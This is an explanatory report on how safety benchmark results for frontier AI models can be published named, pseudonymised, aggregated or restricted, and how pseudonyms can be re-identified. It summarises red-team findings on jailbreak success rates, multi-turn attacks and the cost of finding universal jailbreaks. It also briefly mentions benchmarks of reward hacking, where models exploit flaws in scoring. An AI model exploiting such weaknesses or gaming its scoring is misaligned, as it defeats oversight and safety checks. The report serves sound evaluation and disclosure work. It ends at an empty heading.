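# Publishing anonymised results from safety benchmarks of frontier AI models

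## What does a safety benchmark result contain, and in what forms can it be published?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs, with a rule for scoring the answers, that measures a way an AI model could do harm. Most of the argument about publishing results concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These are currently mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The organisation that runs the test, called the evaluator, may be a company, a university group or a government institute. It sends each input, or prompt, to the model and collects the answers. A grader, who may be a person but is often another AI model, then labels each answer as safe or unsafe.

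Once the evaluator has a score, it can publish the score under the model's name, replace the name with a pseudonym, publish only an average over several models, or send the result privately to a few chosen recipients. There is no standard practice for choosing among these options. Even for the narrower question of how to run and report such tests, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026.

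### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Some benchmarks measure dangerous capability, meaning how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm, so a higher score is worse. WMDP-Chem, for example, has about 400 multiple-choice questions that test chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons.

Other benchmarks measure harmful behaviour under ordinary use. The evaluator sends requests that a careless, vulnerable or malicious member of the public might type, and counts how often the model complies. The best-known industry example is AILuminate, from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official test of 12,000 prompts, spread evenly over twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical or financial advice. The prompt writers imitated naive users and users with a basic grasp of how AI safety measures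 work, but not expert attackers.

Safeguard benchmarks test the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. The evaluator sends jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around these safeguards, and records how often the safeguards hold. The evaluator may also express the result as a cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, and the amount is far higher for the strongest models than for the weakest.

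A refusal counts as a failure to answer in a capability test and as a success in the other two, so a score of 80 per cent could be alarming or reassuring if the type of test is not given. A good record on plain requests also does not carry over to attacks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project, scored nine models, now long out of date, on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Scores fell by 25.9 per cent on average under attack, and the ranking changed too. Claude 3 Haiku fell from second to fourth, and GPT-4 Turbo from third to sixth.

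### Testing with safeguards on and off

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, separates evaluations done before the developer adds safeguards from those done after. Before safeguards are added, evaluators look for the model's maximum capability, using every tool a realistic attacker might have. This tells them how much harm could result if someone bypassed the safeguards, trained them away or stole the model. Once the safeguards are in place, evaluators test them to learn what a user of the finished product can get from it.

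Neither test can replace the other. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) considers the four combinations of results. A model with no dangerous capability and firm refusals is probably safe to release in any form. If the model lacks the capability but its refusals are weak, release may still be fine, but the result is a warning about the developer's next, more capable model. A model with dangerous capability and firm refusals may be acceptable to release if users can reach it only through the developer's own service. Safety then depends on protecting the model's weights (the file of numbers that constitutes it) and preventing jailbreaks. A model with dangerous capability and weak refusals needs stronger safeguards before any release.

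Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the day. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70 to 75 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, against 55 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asked for plainly dangerous help, GPT-4o complied about half the time and the other three 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Either test alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of o1, because the capability test groups it with GPT-4o and the refusal test groups it with Claude and Gemini. The numbers deserve little weight, and the team presents the exercise as an illustration. The refusal test had 39 questions, so "10 to 15 per cent" means four to six answers. The team also had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated capability from questions mild enough that the models rarely refused them.

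Results from tests with safeguards on can also mislead when a model fails to understand a harmful request. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some openly available models looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request and so never fulfilled it. A more capable successor with the same safeguards might understand the request and fulfil it.

The state of the safeguards is therefore part of the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

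### The layers of a result

Suppose an evaluator runs a safeguard benchmark of 1,200 prompts on five fictional models with their safeguards on. Alder gives safe answers to 92 per cent of the prompts, Birch to 85, Cedar to 78, Dogwood to 71 and Elm to 60. Their unsafe answers number 96, 180, 264, 348 and 480 respectively. The evaluator's files contain much more than these five scores.

**Model and version.** A name such as "Alder" is an incomplete description because developers update models under the same name. A score published with only the name may belong to a version that is no longer sold. Kaiyom and colleagues stressed that their top score belonged to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the October one. The International Network adds that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, so the record should include the provider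 and the settings. Ghosh and colleagues note that a model accessed through its developer's own service may have safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks.

**Overall score.** The evaluator can choose how precisely to report the overall score. AILuminate divides a model's percentage of unsafe answers by that of a reference system, which its designers derive from the safest small, openly available models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", anything between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires unsafe answers to no more than 0.1 per cent of prompts, regardless of the reference system's score. If the reference system gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of the fictional prompts, Alder would be Very Good and Elm Fair. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would all be Good, so the grades would not show the 14-point difference between Birch and Dogwood. Threshold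 reporting is even less precise, because it tells the public only whether a model has crossed a set line. Bowen and colleagues recommend it as the minimum a developer should disclose about dangerous capabilities.

Some coarseness in published results accurately reflects the uncertainty of the measurement. Ghosh and colleagues judged the grader to be their largest source of error. They had built it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, even if it flagged many safe ones, and the resulting error band can span more than one grade.

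**Score by type of harm.** Elm's 480 failures might be spread evenly across all subjects or concentrated in one, and a school and a chemical company would care about different subjects. AILuminate therefore gives a separate grade for each hazard. These separate scores are less precise, because each rests on fewer prompts. Cedar's score of 78 per cent on 1,200 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way from the choice of prompts (at 95 per cent confidence, treating the prompts as independent). If the prompts were split evenly over twelve types of harm, each type would have 100, and the margin around the same score would be about 8 points. That is more than the 7 points that separate Cedar from Birch above it and from Dogwood below.

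**Class of method.** In a safeguard test, the evaluator also learns which broad families of jailbreak succeeded against which model. Ghosh and colleagues published an early chart of such results for three AI systems, and techniques that worked on one were often less effective on another. This layer shows where each model is weak, so it may be the most useful one for a developer deciding what to repair, and it is also useful to an attacker.

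**Test inputs and transcripts.** The most detailed level of a result contains the prompts and the models' full answers. Other researchers need them to check the grading. But a developer that has the prompts can train its model on them and raise the score without making the model any safer, so many evaluators keep a held-out test set of inputs that they never release. Publishing the transcript of a successful jailbreak also reveals both the harmful answer and the input that produced it.

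### Four forms of publication

A *named result* identifies the model and its developer. An *anonymised result* still gives each model its own row but puts a pseudonym where the name was. An *aggregate result* covers several models at once and has no row for any of them; Ghosh and colleagues reported their image pilot this way, with unsafe answers below 1 per cent for commercial systems and up to 14 per cent for open ones. A *restricted result* goes only to chosen recipients, such as the developer or a government. With the five fictional models, the forms look like this:

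| Form | What the evaluator releases |
|---|---|
| Named | Alder 92, Birch 85, Cedar 78, Dogwood 71, Elm 60 |
| Anonymised | Model 1: 71, Model 2: 92, Model 3: 60, Model 4: 85, Model 5: 78 |
| Aggregate | Five models gave safe answers to 77.2 per cent of prompts on average |
| Restricted | Nothing in public; each developer receives its own row, the regulator all five |

A buyer can use the named table to decide to prefer Alder, or to ask Elm's developer hard questions. The anonymised table shows the same 32-point spread, so the buyer learns that the choice of model matters a great deal but not which model to choose. A buyer could easily take the average as a description of the market, although it is close to Cedar's score and far from those of Alder and Elm, two of the five models. If the results are restricted, the buyer sees only what a seller agrees to show.

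A regulator that receives the restricted result, by contrast, has all five rows and perhaps the transcripts, which is more than any public table would contain. If it has only the anonymised table, it can see that some model on the market fails on two prompts in five. That might justify a general rule, but the regulator cannot order anyone to fix the problem. Averages are useful to it mainly for following trends from year to year.

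Birch's developer can use the named table to see how its model ranks against each rival. The anonymised table hides which rival got which score, but the developer probably knows Birch's own score, so it can find 85 in the fourth row and conclude that Birch came second. Even from the average alone, it can work out how its rivals did on average. Five models averaging 77.2 have a total score of 386, and subtracting Birch's 85 and dividing by four gives 75.25.

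An attacker can use the named table to decide which models to try first, starting with Elm, which failed five times as often as Alder. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker could have tested all five models anyway. If the table uses pseudonyms and there are no other clues, the attacker has a one-in-five chance of guessing which model is the weak one, but other clues often exist and can reveal which model a pseudonym refers to. The average doesn't identify a target, and a restricted result gives the attacker nothing unless it leaks.

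### Separate decisions for separate layers

The table above shows only overall scores, but an evaluator also chooses in what form to publish each of the other layers. For the AILuminate safety test, MLCommons publishes overall and hazard-specific grades under the vendors' names. Ghosh and colleagues report that the official prompts are confidential, that only a tenth of a parallel practice set is freely available, and that the make-up of the grader is also secret, so that developers cannot add a copy of it to a model as a filter and get a perfect score. For the draft jailbreak test in the same family, MLCommons removes the models' names from the report, as its policy is for benchmarks still in development. It also anonymised the results of an early version of the safety test, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024).

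*SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, is among the benchmarks whose results are published most openly. The Stanford group AIMS lists responses to the individual items for 81 models on its page for the benchmark. The requests are so crude that releasing them reveals very little. Results from biology tests are harder to publish safely. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts information from such tests into what the public may see, what should stay within trusted networks of experts and what should remain private. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar split for dangerous capabilities in general, in which developers would give full methods and results to a government institute in confidence and the institute would write the public summary.

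So an evaluator has to decide which layers of a result to release, to whom, and when, not just whether to publish it. It could name Elm and publish its 60 per cent result while withholding the jailbreaks that worked, or describe the families of jailbreak that worked across all five models without naming the models. It could also send Elm's developer the transcripts now and add Elm's name to a public table after the developer has fixed the model.

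## Who has withheld model names, and for what reasons?

The clearest examples of anonymised safety results come from the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and MLCommons, an industry consortium. The institute withheld the names of five models in May 2024 without explaining why. MLCommons withheld the names of 39 models in October 2025, when it published the draft jailbreak test mentioned above, and gave its reasons. Both have named models in other publications.

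### Five models named after colours

The UK's AI Safety Institute, or AISI, tested five large language models that the public was already using. It described them only as releases from "major labs" and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. (The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

For the chemistry and biology test, AISI used more than 600 private questions written by experts. It compared the models' answers with those of people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and took up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as these people, but Green did marginally worse. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the other models.

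For the hacking test, AISI set 83 public puzzles aimed at high-school students, 12 aimed at university students, and 10 of its own that could not have been in any model's training data. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but made little progress on the university ones. AISI also had Purple, Blue and Green carry out software tasks without supervision. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. Green completed less than 10 per cent of the short tasks.

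AISI reported safeguard results for every model except Yellow. It asked harmful questions plainly and then with jailbreaks. Most models rarely complied with the plain questions, but Green complied with up to 28 per cent of those in AISI's private set. With jailbreaks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* gives that share as 90 to 100 per cent.

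Names would have added little to the jailbreak finding. All four models failed almost completely, so a reader could not have used the names to pick a safer one. AISI had also developed a different jailbreak for each model, so the results were not directly comparable. Names would have been more useful for the result on plain questions, where Green was unusually willing to answer harmful ones. Green's users had good reason to want to know this, and the pseudonym kept it from them. Green's developer knew, because AISI sent each developer detailed findings about its own model. In the terms used above, AISI combined an anonymised result for the public with a restricted one for each developer.

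The institute has since named models. In April 2026 it published "Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities", about a model from Anthropic. A pseudonym would make little sense in a report on a single model, since readers would learn only that some model has certain abilities. The report therefore doesn't show that the institute has stopped anonymising models when it compares several.

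### Thirty-nine numbered systems

The MLCommons test was much larger. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave 39 language models 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's practice set. They then altered every prompt with every jailbreak technique in the test and ran the models again. The same grader scored both rounds. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.89 per cent on the plain prompts to 60.07 per cent on the altered ones.

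The team also converted each model's scores into AILuminate's grades. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade, 29 of them by one grade and six by two, and no model did better than Good. Scores fell by similar amounts for most types of harm. The exception was sexual content, which fell by only 6.4 points on average but had the lowest score to begin with.

A smaller test with images covered five models, 400 prompts and two techniques. The average share of safe responses fell from 83.25 to 57.98 per cent. One technique always worked against one model and never against another, so the average is a poor guide to how either model would behave.

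MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists each language model as "De-Identified System" with a number from 1 to 39, beside its two grades, so readers cannot tell which models were tested. Goel and colleagues also replaced the names of the jailbreak techniques with numbers.

MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks is to remove model names and to test only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The fall of about 20 points was therefore measured on open-weight models of mid-2025, not on the closed frontier models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer only through their own services or partners. Goel and colleagues accept that readers may expect closed models to hold up better.

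MLCommons does name models in the results of its finished safety test. One results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists Mistral Large with output moderation as Very Good, and Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct as Good. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that this version launched in December, the same year as the anonymised draft.

MLCommons has been slower to name models in its jailbreak benchmark. In its FAQ about the draft, it planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with public leaderboards that identify the models. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead released version 0.7, a method for classifying jailbreaks that included no model scores, and described it as "not a Benchmark release". In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5, with de-identified results, as its jailbreak benchmark.

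### Publishing no scores at all

An evaluator can also withhold all of its results from the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* quotes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that requires federal agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials will use this process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" under the order. They need to know each model's score, but classification keeps the scores from anyone without clearance.

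The organisers of the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark released their tests but did not publish failure rates for any model. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, participants made more than 42,000 attempts to get an AI model to misbehave, and the organisers published the 4,216 tests that passed validation. Anyone with the money and skill to run the tests can now produce a named result, so model names are not secret here as they are for AILuminate's 39 systems. A school or small company without those resources still can't find out which chatbot is safe in Hausa.

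### Unfinished methods

MLCommons withholds model names mainly because its draft benchmarks are not yet reliable enough to judge a particular product. Goel and colleagues intended version 0.5 to show that the test produces a useful signal, and left high reliability to version 1.0. The details of the draft support their view that it is not yet reliable enough.

One weakness is how the team chose and ran the models. They started from the 100 highest-placed open models on LMSys Arena, a public ranking site, sorted them by how easy they were to run, and skipped any that failed to work in the test. They spent no engineering time checking that each model ran correctly, which they considered acceptable because the results would be anonymous. A low score could therefore come from a faulty set-up instead of weak safeguards, and a developer named beside such a score would have had a fair complaint.

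The promise of anonymity was a response to the low reliability, but it was also one of the causes, because the team would have had to check each model if it had planned to publish names.

The grader is a more serious weakness and takes longer to fix. It can pass an unsafe answer as safe or flag a safe answer as unsafe. Suppose that the earlier scores of the five fictional models, Alder to Elm, are their true shares of safe answers, and that the grader passes 20 per cent of unsafe answers and flags 30 per cent of safe ones. Alder's measured score is then 70 per cent of 92 plus 20 per cent of 8, or 66. Elm's is 70 per cent of 60 plus 20 per cent of 40, or 50. The measured gap between them is 16 points, half the true gap of 32.

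If the error rates are the same for all models, every gap shrinks by the same factor, which is one minus the sum of the two rates. The order survives. It may not survive if the grader handles some models' answers better than others'. Perhaps Cedar refuses in one short sentence that the grader easily recognises, while the other models explain their refusals at length and mention the dangerous subject as they do so. If the grader flags only 10 per cent of Cedar's safe answers, Cedar moves from third place to first:

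| Model | True safe share (%) | Measured, same errors for all (%) | Measured, fewer false alarms for Cedar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 92 | 66 | 66 |
| Birch | 85 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Cedar | 78 | 59 | 74.6 |
| Dogwood | 71 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Elm | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Goel and colleagues argue that AILuminate's grades compensate for noise, because each grade compares a model with a reference system that the same grader has scored. But the grader's errors can still shrink the ratio between the two and so raise the model's grade. If the reference system's true rate of unsafe answers is 10 per cent and Elm's is 40 per cent, Elm's rate is four times as high and should earn it a Poor. With the invented error rates above, the grader flags 35 per cent of the reference system's answers and 50 per cent of Elm's. The ratio is then about 1.4, and Elm gets a Good.

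These invented rates are close to the real ones. Goel and colleagues tested their grader on 921 items they had altered with the jailbreak techniques. They report a false safe rate of 17.1 per cent and a false unsafe rate of 29.7 per cent, and call this accuracy too low for a version 1.0 benchmark.

The chosen grader passed 17.1 per cent of the truly unsafe answers and flagged 29.7 per cent of the truly safe ones. This reading of its error rates, the same as in the fictional example, follows from the figures for the graders that the team rejected, assuming that all the candidates faced the same items. One rejected grader had a false safe rate of 84.8 per cent, and another had a false unsafe rate of 75.9 per cent. If these were shares of all answers, at least 84.8 per cent of the set would have been truly unsafe and at least 75.9 per cent truly safe, which is impossible. If they were shares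 of the answers to which the grader gave a particular label, the first grader's two error rates would imply that at least 84.8 per cent of the set was truly unsafe, and the second grader's that no more than 24.1 per cent was, which is also impossible.

The team measured those rates on attacked prompts, and they can't also hold for answers to plain prompts. With those rates, a perfectly safe model would score 70.3 per cent, but the reported average without attacks was 79.89 per cent.

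The grader's error rates on the 921 items can't hold for every model under attack either. Three models were rated Very Good without attacks. Under attack, one fell to Fair and the other two must have fallen to Good. On MLCommons's published scale for this test, a Good means the grader flagged less than 23.1 per cent of a model's answers. A grader that wrongly flags 29.7 per cent of safe answers would flag at least that share of any model's answers. Either the 921 items were a poor sample of what the grader saw in the main test, or its errors differed from model to model, which is how Cedar came first in the table.

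The same problem affects the main finding, because an unknown part of the 20-point fall in scores under attack may come from the grader. If models gave safe answers to 80 per cent of prompts with or without attacks, and the grader made no mistakes on plain prompts but had the published error rates on attacked ones, the scores would be 80 per cent without attacks and 59.7 per cent with them. The reported averages are 79.89 and 60.07. This is no reason to think that the jailbreaks had no effect, since the grader surely makes some mistakes on plain prompts too, the published rates don't fit all the models, and plenty of other evidence, including AISI's, shows that jailbreaks work.

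Removing the names doesn't fix any of this. It protects a developer from unfair blame, but a reader of the anonymised table, or of the average alone, gets the same doubtful numbers. MLCommons seems to have reached a similar conclusion by February 2026. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) wrote that overall accuracy figures don't show how a grader's reliability varies from one kind of jailbreak to another. They argued that publishing comparative results before someone measures that variation "would risk misleading interpretation", so they published none, even under pseudonyms. They want to check the grader separately on each family of jailbreaks for the next benchmark.

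In AISI's tests, the importance of grader error depends on the claim. The automated grader for the science questions accepted wrong answers as correct less than 1 per cent of the time, but it was much worse at recognising partly correct answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.52 with human graders, who scored 0.8 with one another. Yellow stood out for its incomplete and partly complete answers, so that finding depended on the least reliable part of the grading. This was a good reason not to name Yellow on that evidence. The case for withholding names is much weaker for the jailbreak test, where people also checked the grading and nearly every question eventually got a harmful answer.

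### Developers' consent

A promise of anonymity might also persuade developers to allow tests that they would otherwise refuse. The MLCommons results page that names Mistral Large and two other models also lists three systems that qualified for the benchmark but are missing from the report: a preview of xAI's Grok-3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama 3.3 from NVIDIA. MLCommons says the providers either prohibit benchmarking or asked it to omit their results.

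Such gaps can make a named table misleading. If the developers of Dogwood and Elm opted out, the remaining three fictional models would average 85 per cent instead of 77.2, and the best and worst would be 14 points apart instead of 32. An anonymised table of all five would represent the market more accurately. This is the best argument for withholding names in exchange for developers' consent, but it depends on whether the reluctant developers would agree. The opt-out list doesn't show whether they would, because it records only that they stayed out of a named report. A developer that fears regulation of the whole industry, or expects readers to guess which model is which, could refuse an anonymous test too.

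Consent is also a poor explanation for the two anonymised releases described above. MLCommons tested open-weight models, which an evaluator can download and run without the developer's help. AISI tested models already in public use, and in the safeguard test it sent its attacks through the same API that ordinary customers use. AISI may still have wanted to keep the developers' goodwill for later work, but it didn't say so.

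Developers are closely involved in MLCommons itself. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have worked with its AI risk group. These developers bring expertise to the group, and they also have an interest in how their products appear. There is no evidence that they asked for the policy on drafts. Membership does not amount to consent to be named, since NVIDIA is on both this list and the opt-out list.

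Other evaluators name closed models in public, and some fund the tests themselves. Gray Swan (2026), which also runs private evaluations for AI developers, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with 17 benchmarks. It funds the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. In its announcement, the company named the five Anthropic and OpenAI models with the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. The same company can therefore name models in tests it commissions itself and keep results private in tests commissioned by developers.

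The developer's consent matters more when the evaluator needs something only the developer can supply, such as access before release or a version of the model without safeguards. The developer can then set conditions, and what the evaluator may publish depends on the contract.

### Avoiding rankings

Goel and colleagues also prioritised their methodology over "leader-board ranking comparisons". Ranking models by safety is risky even with a sound grader, because the order can depend on which test the evaluator chose.

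Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that they used about 30,000 single prompts, then nearly 7,000 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over a conversation. Anthropic's Claude models were the strongest against single prompts, which succeeded only a few per cent of the time, but in conversations the rate rose to between 11 and 16 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8 per cent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rate rose from about 18 per cent on single prompts to 73 per cent in conversations.

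A buyer who saw only the single-prompt ranking would have thought Nova 2 Lite was one of the weaker choices. Even in the conversation ranking, the position of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast depends on its reasoning mode. Attacks succeeded 88 per cent of the time with reasoning off, the worst result in the group, and about half as often with it on.

Cisco responded by naming the models and publishing both sets of scores with approximate margins of error. This seems better than withholding the names, because a disagreement between two tests is useful to a buyer who knows which models it concerns and which kind of attack to worry about. Without the names, the buyer would learn only to be cautious about benchmarks in general.

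Some differences between models are also so large that ranking them is hard to object to. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four named models for its leaderboard. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200. A few mislabelled answers could not produce a gap that large between the two pairs of models. But the test does not support ranking either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above the other, because it found no universal jailbreak for either.

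Pseudonyms don't remove the ranking. Goel and colleagues numbered their 39 systems from the smallest drop in score under attack (System 1) to the largest (System 39). An evaluator that wants to discourage ranking can list models alphabetically, or publish only broad grades like AILuminate's, which gave Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct the same grade.

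## How are results anonymised, and can the models still be identified?

Replacing a model's name with a colour or a number is enough to stop a casual reader from identifying it. A more determined reader can look for clues in the scores, in the evaluator's account of how it chose the models, and in the wording of any answers it releases. Using such clues to work out which model a pseudonym stands for is called re-identification. It is easier with AI models than with patients in a medical survey, because there are few frontier models and most of them will answer the same questions again for anyone who pays. To prevent re-identification, an evaluator has to change much more than the names.

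### From a named table to an anonymised one

An evaluator can give each model one pseudonym for all tests or a new one for each test. AISI used the same colour for each model throughout, so readers could see that Green, the model most willing to answer plainly harmful questions, was also relatively weak at science and software tasks. If the colours had changed with each test, readers could not have seen this and might have feared that the most compliant model was also one of the most capable. However, fixed colours also give anyone trying to identify Green several results to compare instead of one.

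Goel and colleagues numbered their models consistently across only some of their results. Each of the 39 language models keeps the same number for its grades with and without attacks, but the image test has its own numbering, so System 3 there may not be the same model as System 3 in the main list.

The order of the rows can also reveal which model is which, unless it is random. If the evaluator had numbered the five fictional models in alphabetical order, anyone who guessed which models were in the test could have matched every number to a name.

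Turning scores into grades makes them harder to match with results from elsewhere, but publishing the cut-offs can reveal the score used to set them. The fictional reference system gives unsafe answers 22 per cent of the time, which would put the boundaries between AILuminate's grades at 11, 33 and 66 per cent. A reader who sees those boundaries can work back to the 22. MLCommons prints its boundaries as percentages, so readers can recover its reference system's score from a page that otherwise gives only grades.

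Dates and version names are strong clues to a model's identity, because a developer may release only a few major models a year. But readers need them to tell whether a failure concerns a current product or one that its developer has since replaced. Readers also need dates to follow changes over time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI wanted to illustrate trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and relied mainly on aggregated results. But many of the report's charts plot the best result so far against time, so each upward step shows roughly when a new model took the lead. One of its main safeguard findings is a fortyfold difference in the expert effort required to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and readers need that interval to tell how fast safeguards were improving.

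Goel and colleagues numbered the jailbreak techniques instead of naming them, mainly to keep them from attackers, but this also helps keep the models anonymous. All but one of the techniques lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, and the models varied widely in which techniques affected them. A model's scores across the techniques would therefore be very distinctive, but readers can't identify the model by running the same tests on candidates, because they don't know what "Tactic 7" is.

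Someone then has to keep or destroy the key, the list that links pseudonyms to names. AISI needed this information to send each developer the findings on its own model. An evaluator with the key can correct an error, track the same model in next year's test, or publish the name once the developer has fixed the problem. But the key can leak, and a court might demand it. If the evaluator leaves it with an outside body, fewer people in the evaluator's office could leak it, but there is another organisation to trust. Destroying the key suits a one-off study whose author will never need it again. Even then, anyone who still has the test files and can run the models could rebuild it.

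### Hiding a model among others

Statisticians who release records about people use k-anonymity to measure how well a row is hidden. They first list the columns whose values a reader could learn elsewhere. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same values in those columns as at least k − 1 other rows. In a table of benchmark results where k is 3, a reader who knows those values for a particular model will still find at least three rows that could be that model's.

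Suppose the evaluator publishes bands instead of scores for the five fictional models:

| Published band (% safe answers) | Models in the band | Rows that look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | Alder | 1 |
| 70 to 89 | Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 3 |
| Below 70 | Elm | 1 |

Birch, Cedar and Dogwood share a band, so the band alone doesn't show which is which. Alder and Elm are alone in their bands, so k for the whole table is 1. This problem is common with safety results because the fewest models have scores close to the best and worst. The developer of the worst model is also the one that most wants its model to stay anonymous.

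The evaluator can widen the bands. A single boundary at 75 puts Alder, Birch and Cedar above it and Dogwood and Elm below, which gives a k of 2. Five rows can't form two groups of three, so to reach a k of 3 the evaluator would have to put all the models in one band and publish only that they scored between 60 and 92. It could instead leave out Alder and Elm, but the range would shrink from 32 points to 14, and the table would no longer show that one model failed two prompts in five.

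Even with 39 language models in the MLCommons table, k is still 1 when they are grouped by their two published grades, because only one system fell from Very Good to Fair under attack. But to identify that system from its grades, a reader would need to know both from another source, and the lower one depends on attacks that Goel and colleagues have not disclosed.

A high k also doesn't protect a model if all the models it could be confused with have the same result. All four models failed AISI's jailbreak test almost completely, so a reader who learned that a particular model was among them would know how it had done without knowing its colour label.

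### Adding noise

If an evaluator publishes only an average, readers have no rows to match to models, but a second average can still reveal a model's score. The five fictional models average 77.2. If Elm's developer withdraws and the evaluator reports that the remaining four average 81.5, a reader can multiply each average by the number of models to get totals of 386 and 326. The difference is Elm's score of 60.

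Differential privacy prevents this by making the published figure slightly random. A publication method is differentially private, with parameter ε (epsilon), if changing any one row of the data changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At an ε of 1, whatever figure the evaluator publishes was at most about 2.7 times as likely with Elm's true score as with any other score Elm might have had. A smaller ε gives more protection.

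For an average, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of this noise, which is also its average size, is the largest change one row could make to the average, divided by ε.

In a survey of 10,000 people who each give a score between 0 and 100, one person can move the average by at most 0.01 points. At an ε of 1, the noise therefore has a scale of 0.01, which is too small to notice. With five AI models, one model can move the average by up to 20 points, so the noise has a scale of 20 and would push the published figure more than 20 points from the truth over a third of the time. The fictional average of 77.2 could easily come out as 55 or 95, when the gap between the best and worst models is only 32 points. An ε of 10 would cut the scale to 2 points, but the factor e^ε would then be about 22,000,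 which guarantees almost no privacy.

With 39 models, as in the MLCommons test, the noise added to one average has a scale of about 2.6 points. That would be tolerable, but every further figure reveals a little more about the same models. Goel and colleagues reported averages for twelve types of harm, each with and without attacks. To publish all 24 under a combined ε of 1, they would have had to add noise with a scale of about 62 points to each. Differential privacy was designed for large populations, and there are too few frontier models for it to work.

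### Narrowing the candidate set

The candidate set is the set of models that a pseudonym could stand for, given everything a reader knows. For the fictional table, the set contains five models if readers know which ones the evaluator tested, and many more if they don't.

Evaluators often narrow the set of possible models when they explain how they chose them. Goel and colleagues took their 100 open-weight candidates from a public ranking and gave its date, 28 August 2025, so a reader with a copy of that ranking can rule out every closed model and nearly all open ones. Because the team sorted the candidates by how easy they were to run, a reader can also infer that the easiest ones are more likely to be among the 39. The candidate set is smaller still for the five systems in the image test, because those models had to accept images. However, the team sometimes substituted another model from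 the same company, which makes that set slightly less certain.

The rule also makes the tested models somewhat harder to identify. Only 39 of about 100 candidates appear in the results, so a reader who finds a model that fits a row can't be sure the team tested it.

AISI revealed less. It said only that its five models came from major labs and were in public use, and the date of the post, May 2024, rules out anything released later. This protects the models better, but readers can't judge how well the five represent the market. Under the MLCommons rule, readers can see that the 20-point fall describes popular open-weight models that were convenient to run. An evaluator can provide this information and still partly hide which models it tested by publishing a long list of candidates, testing a random selection from it, and keeping the selection secret.

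### Matching the scores

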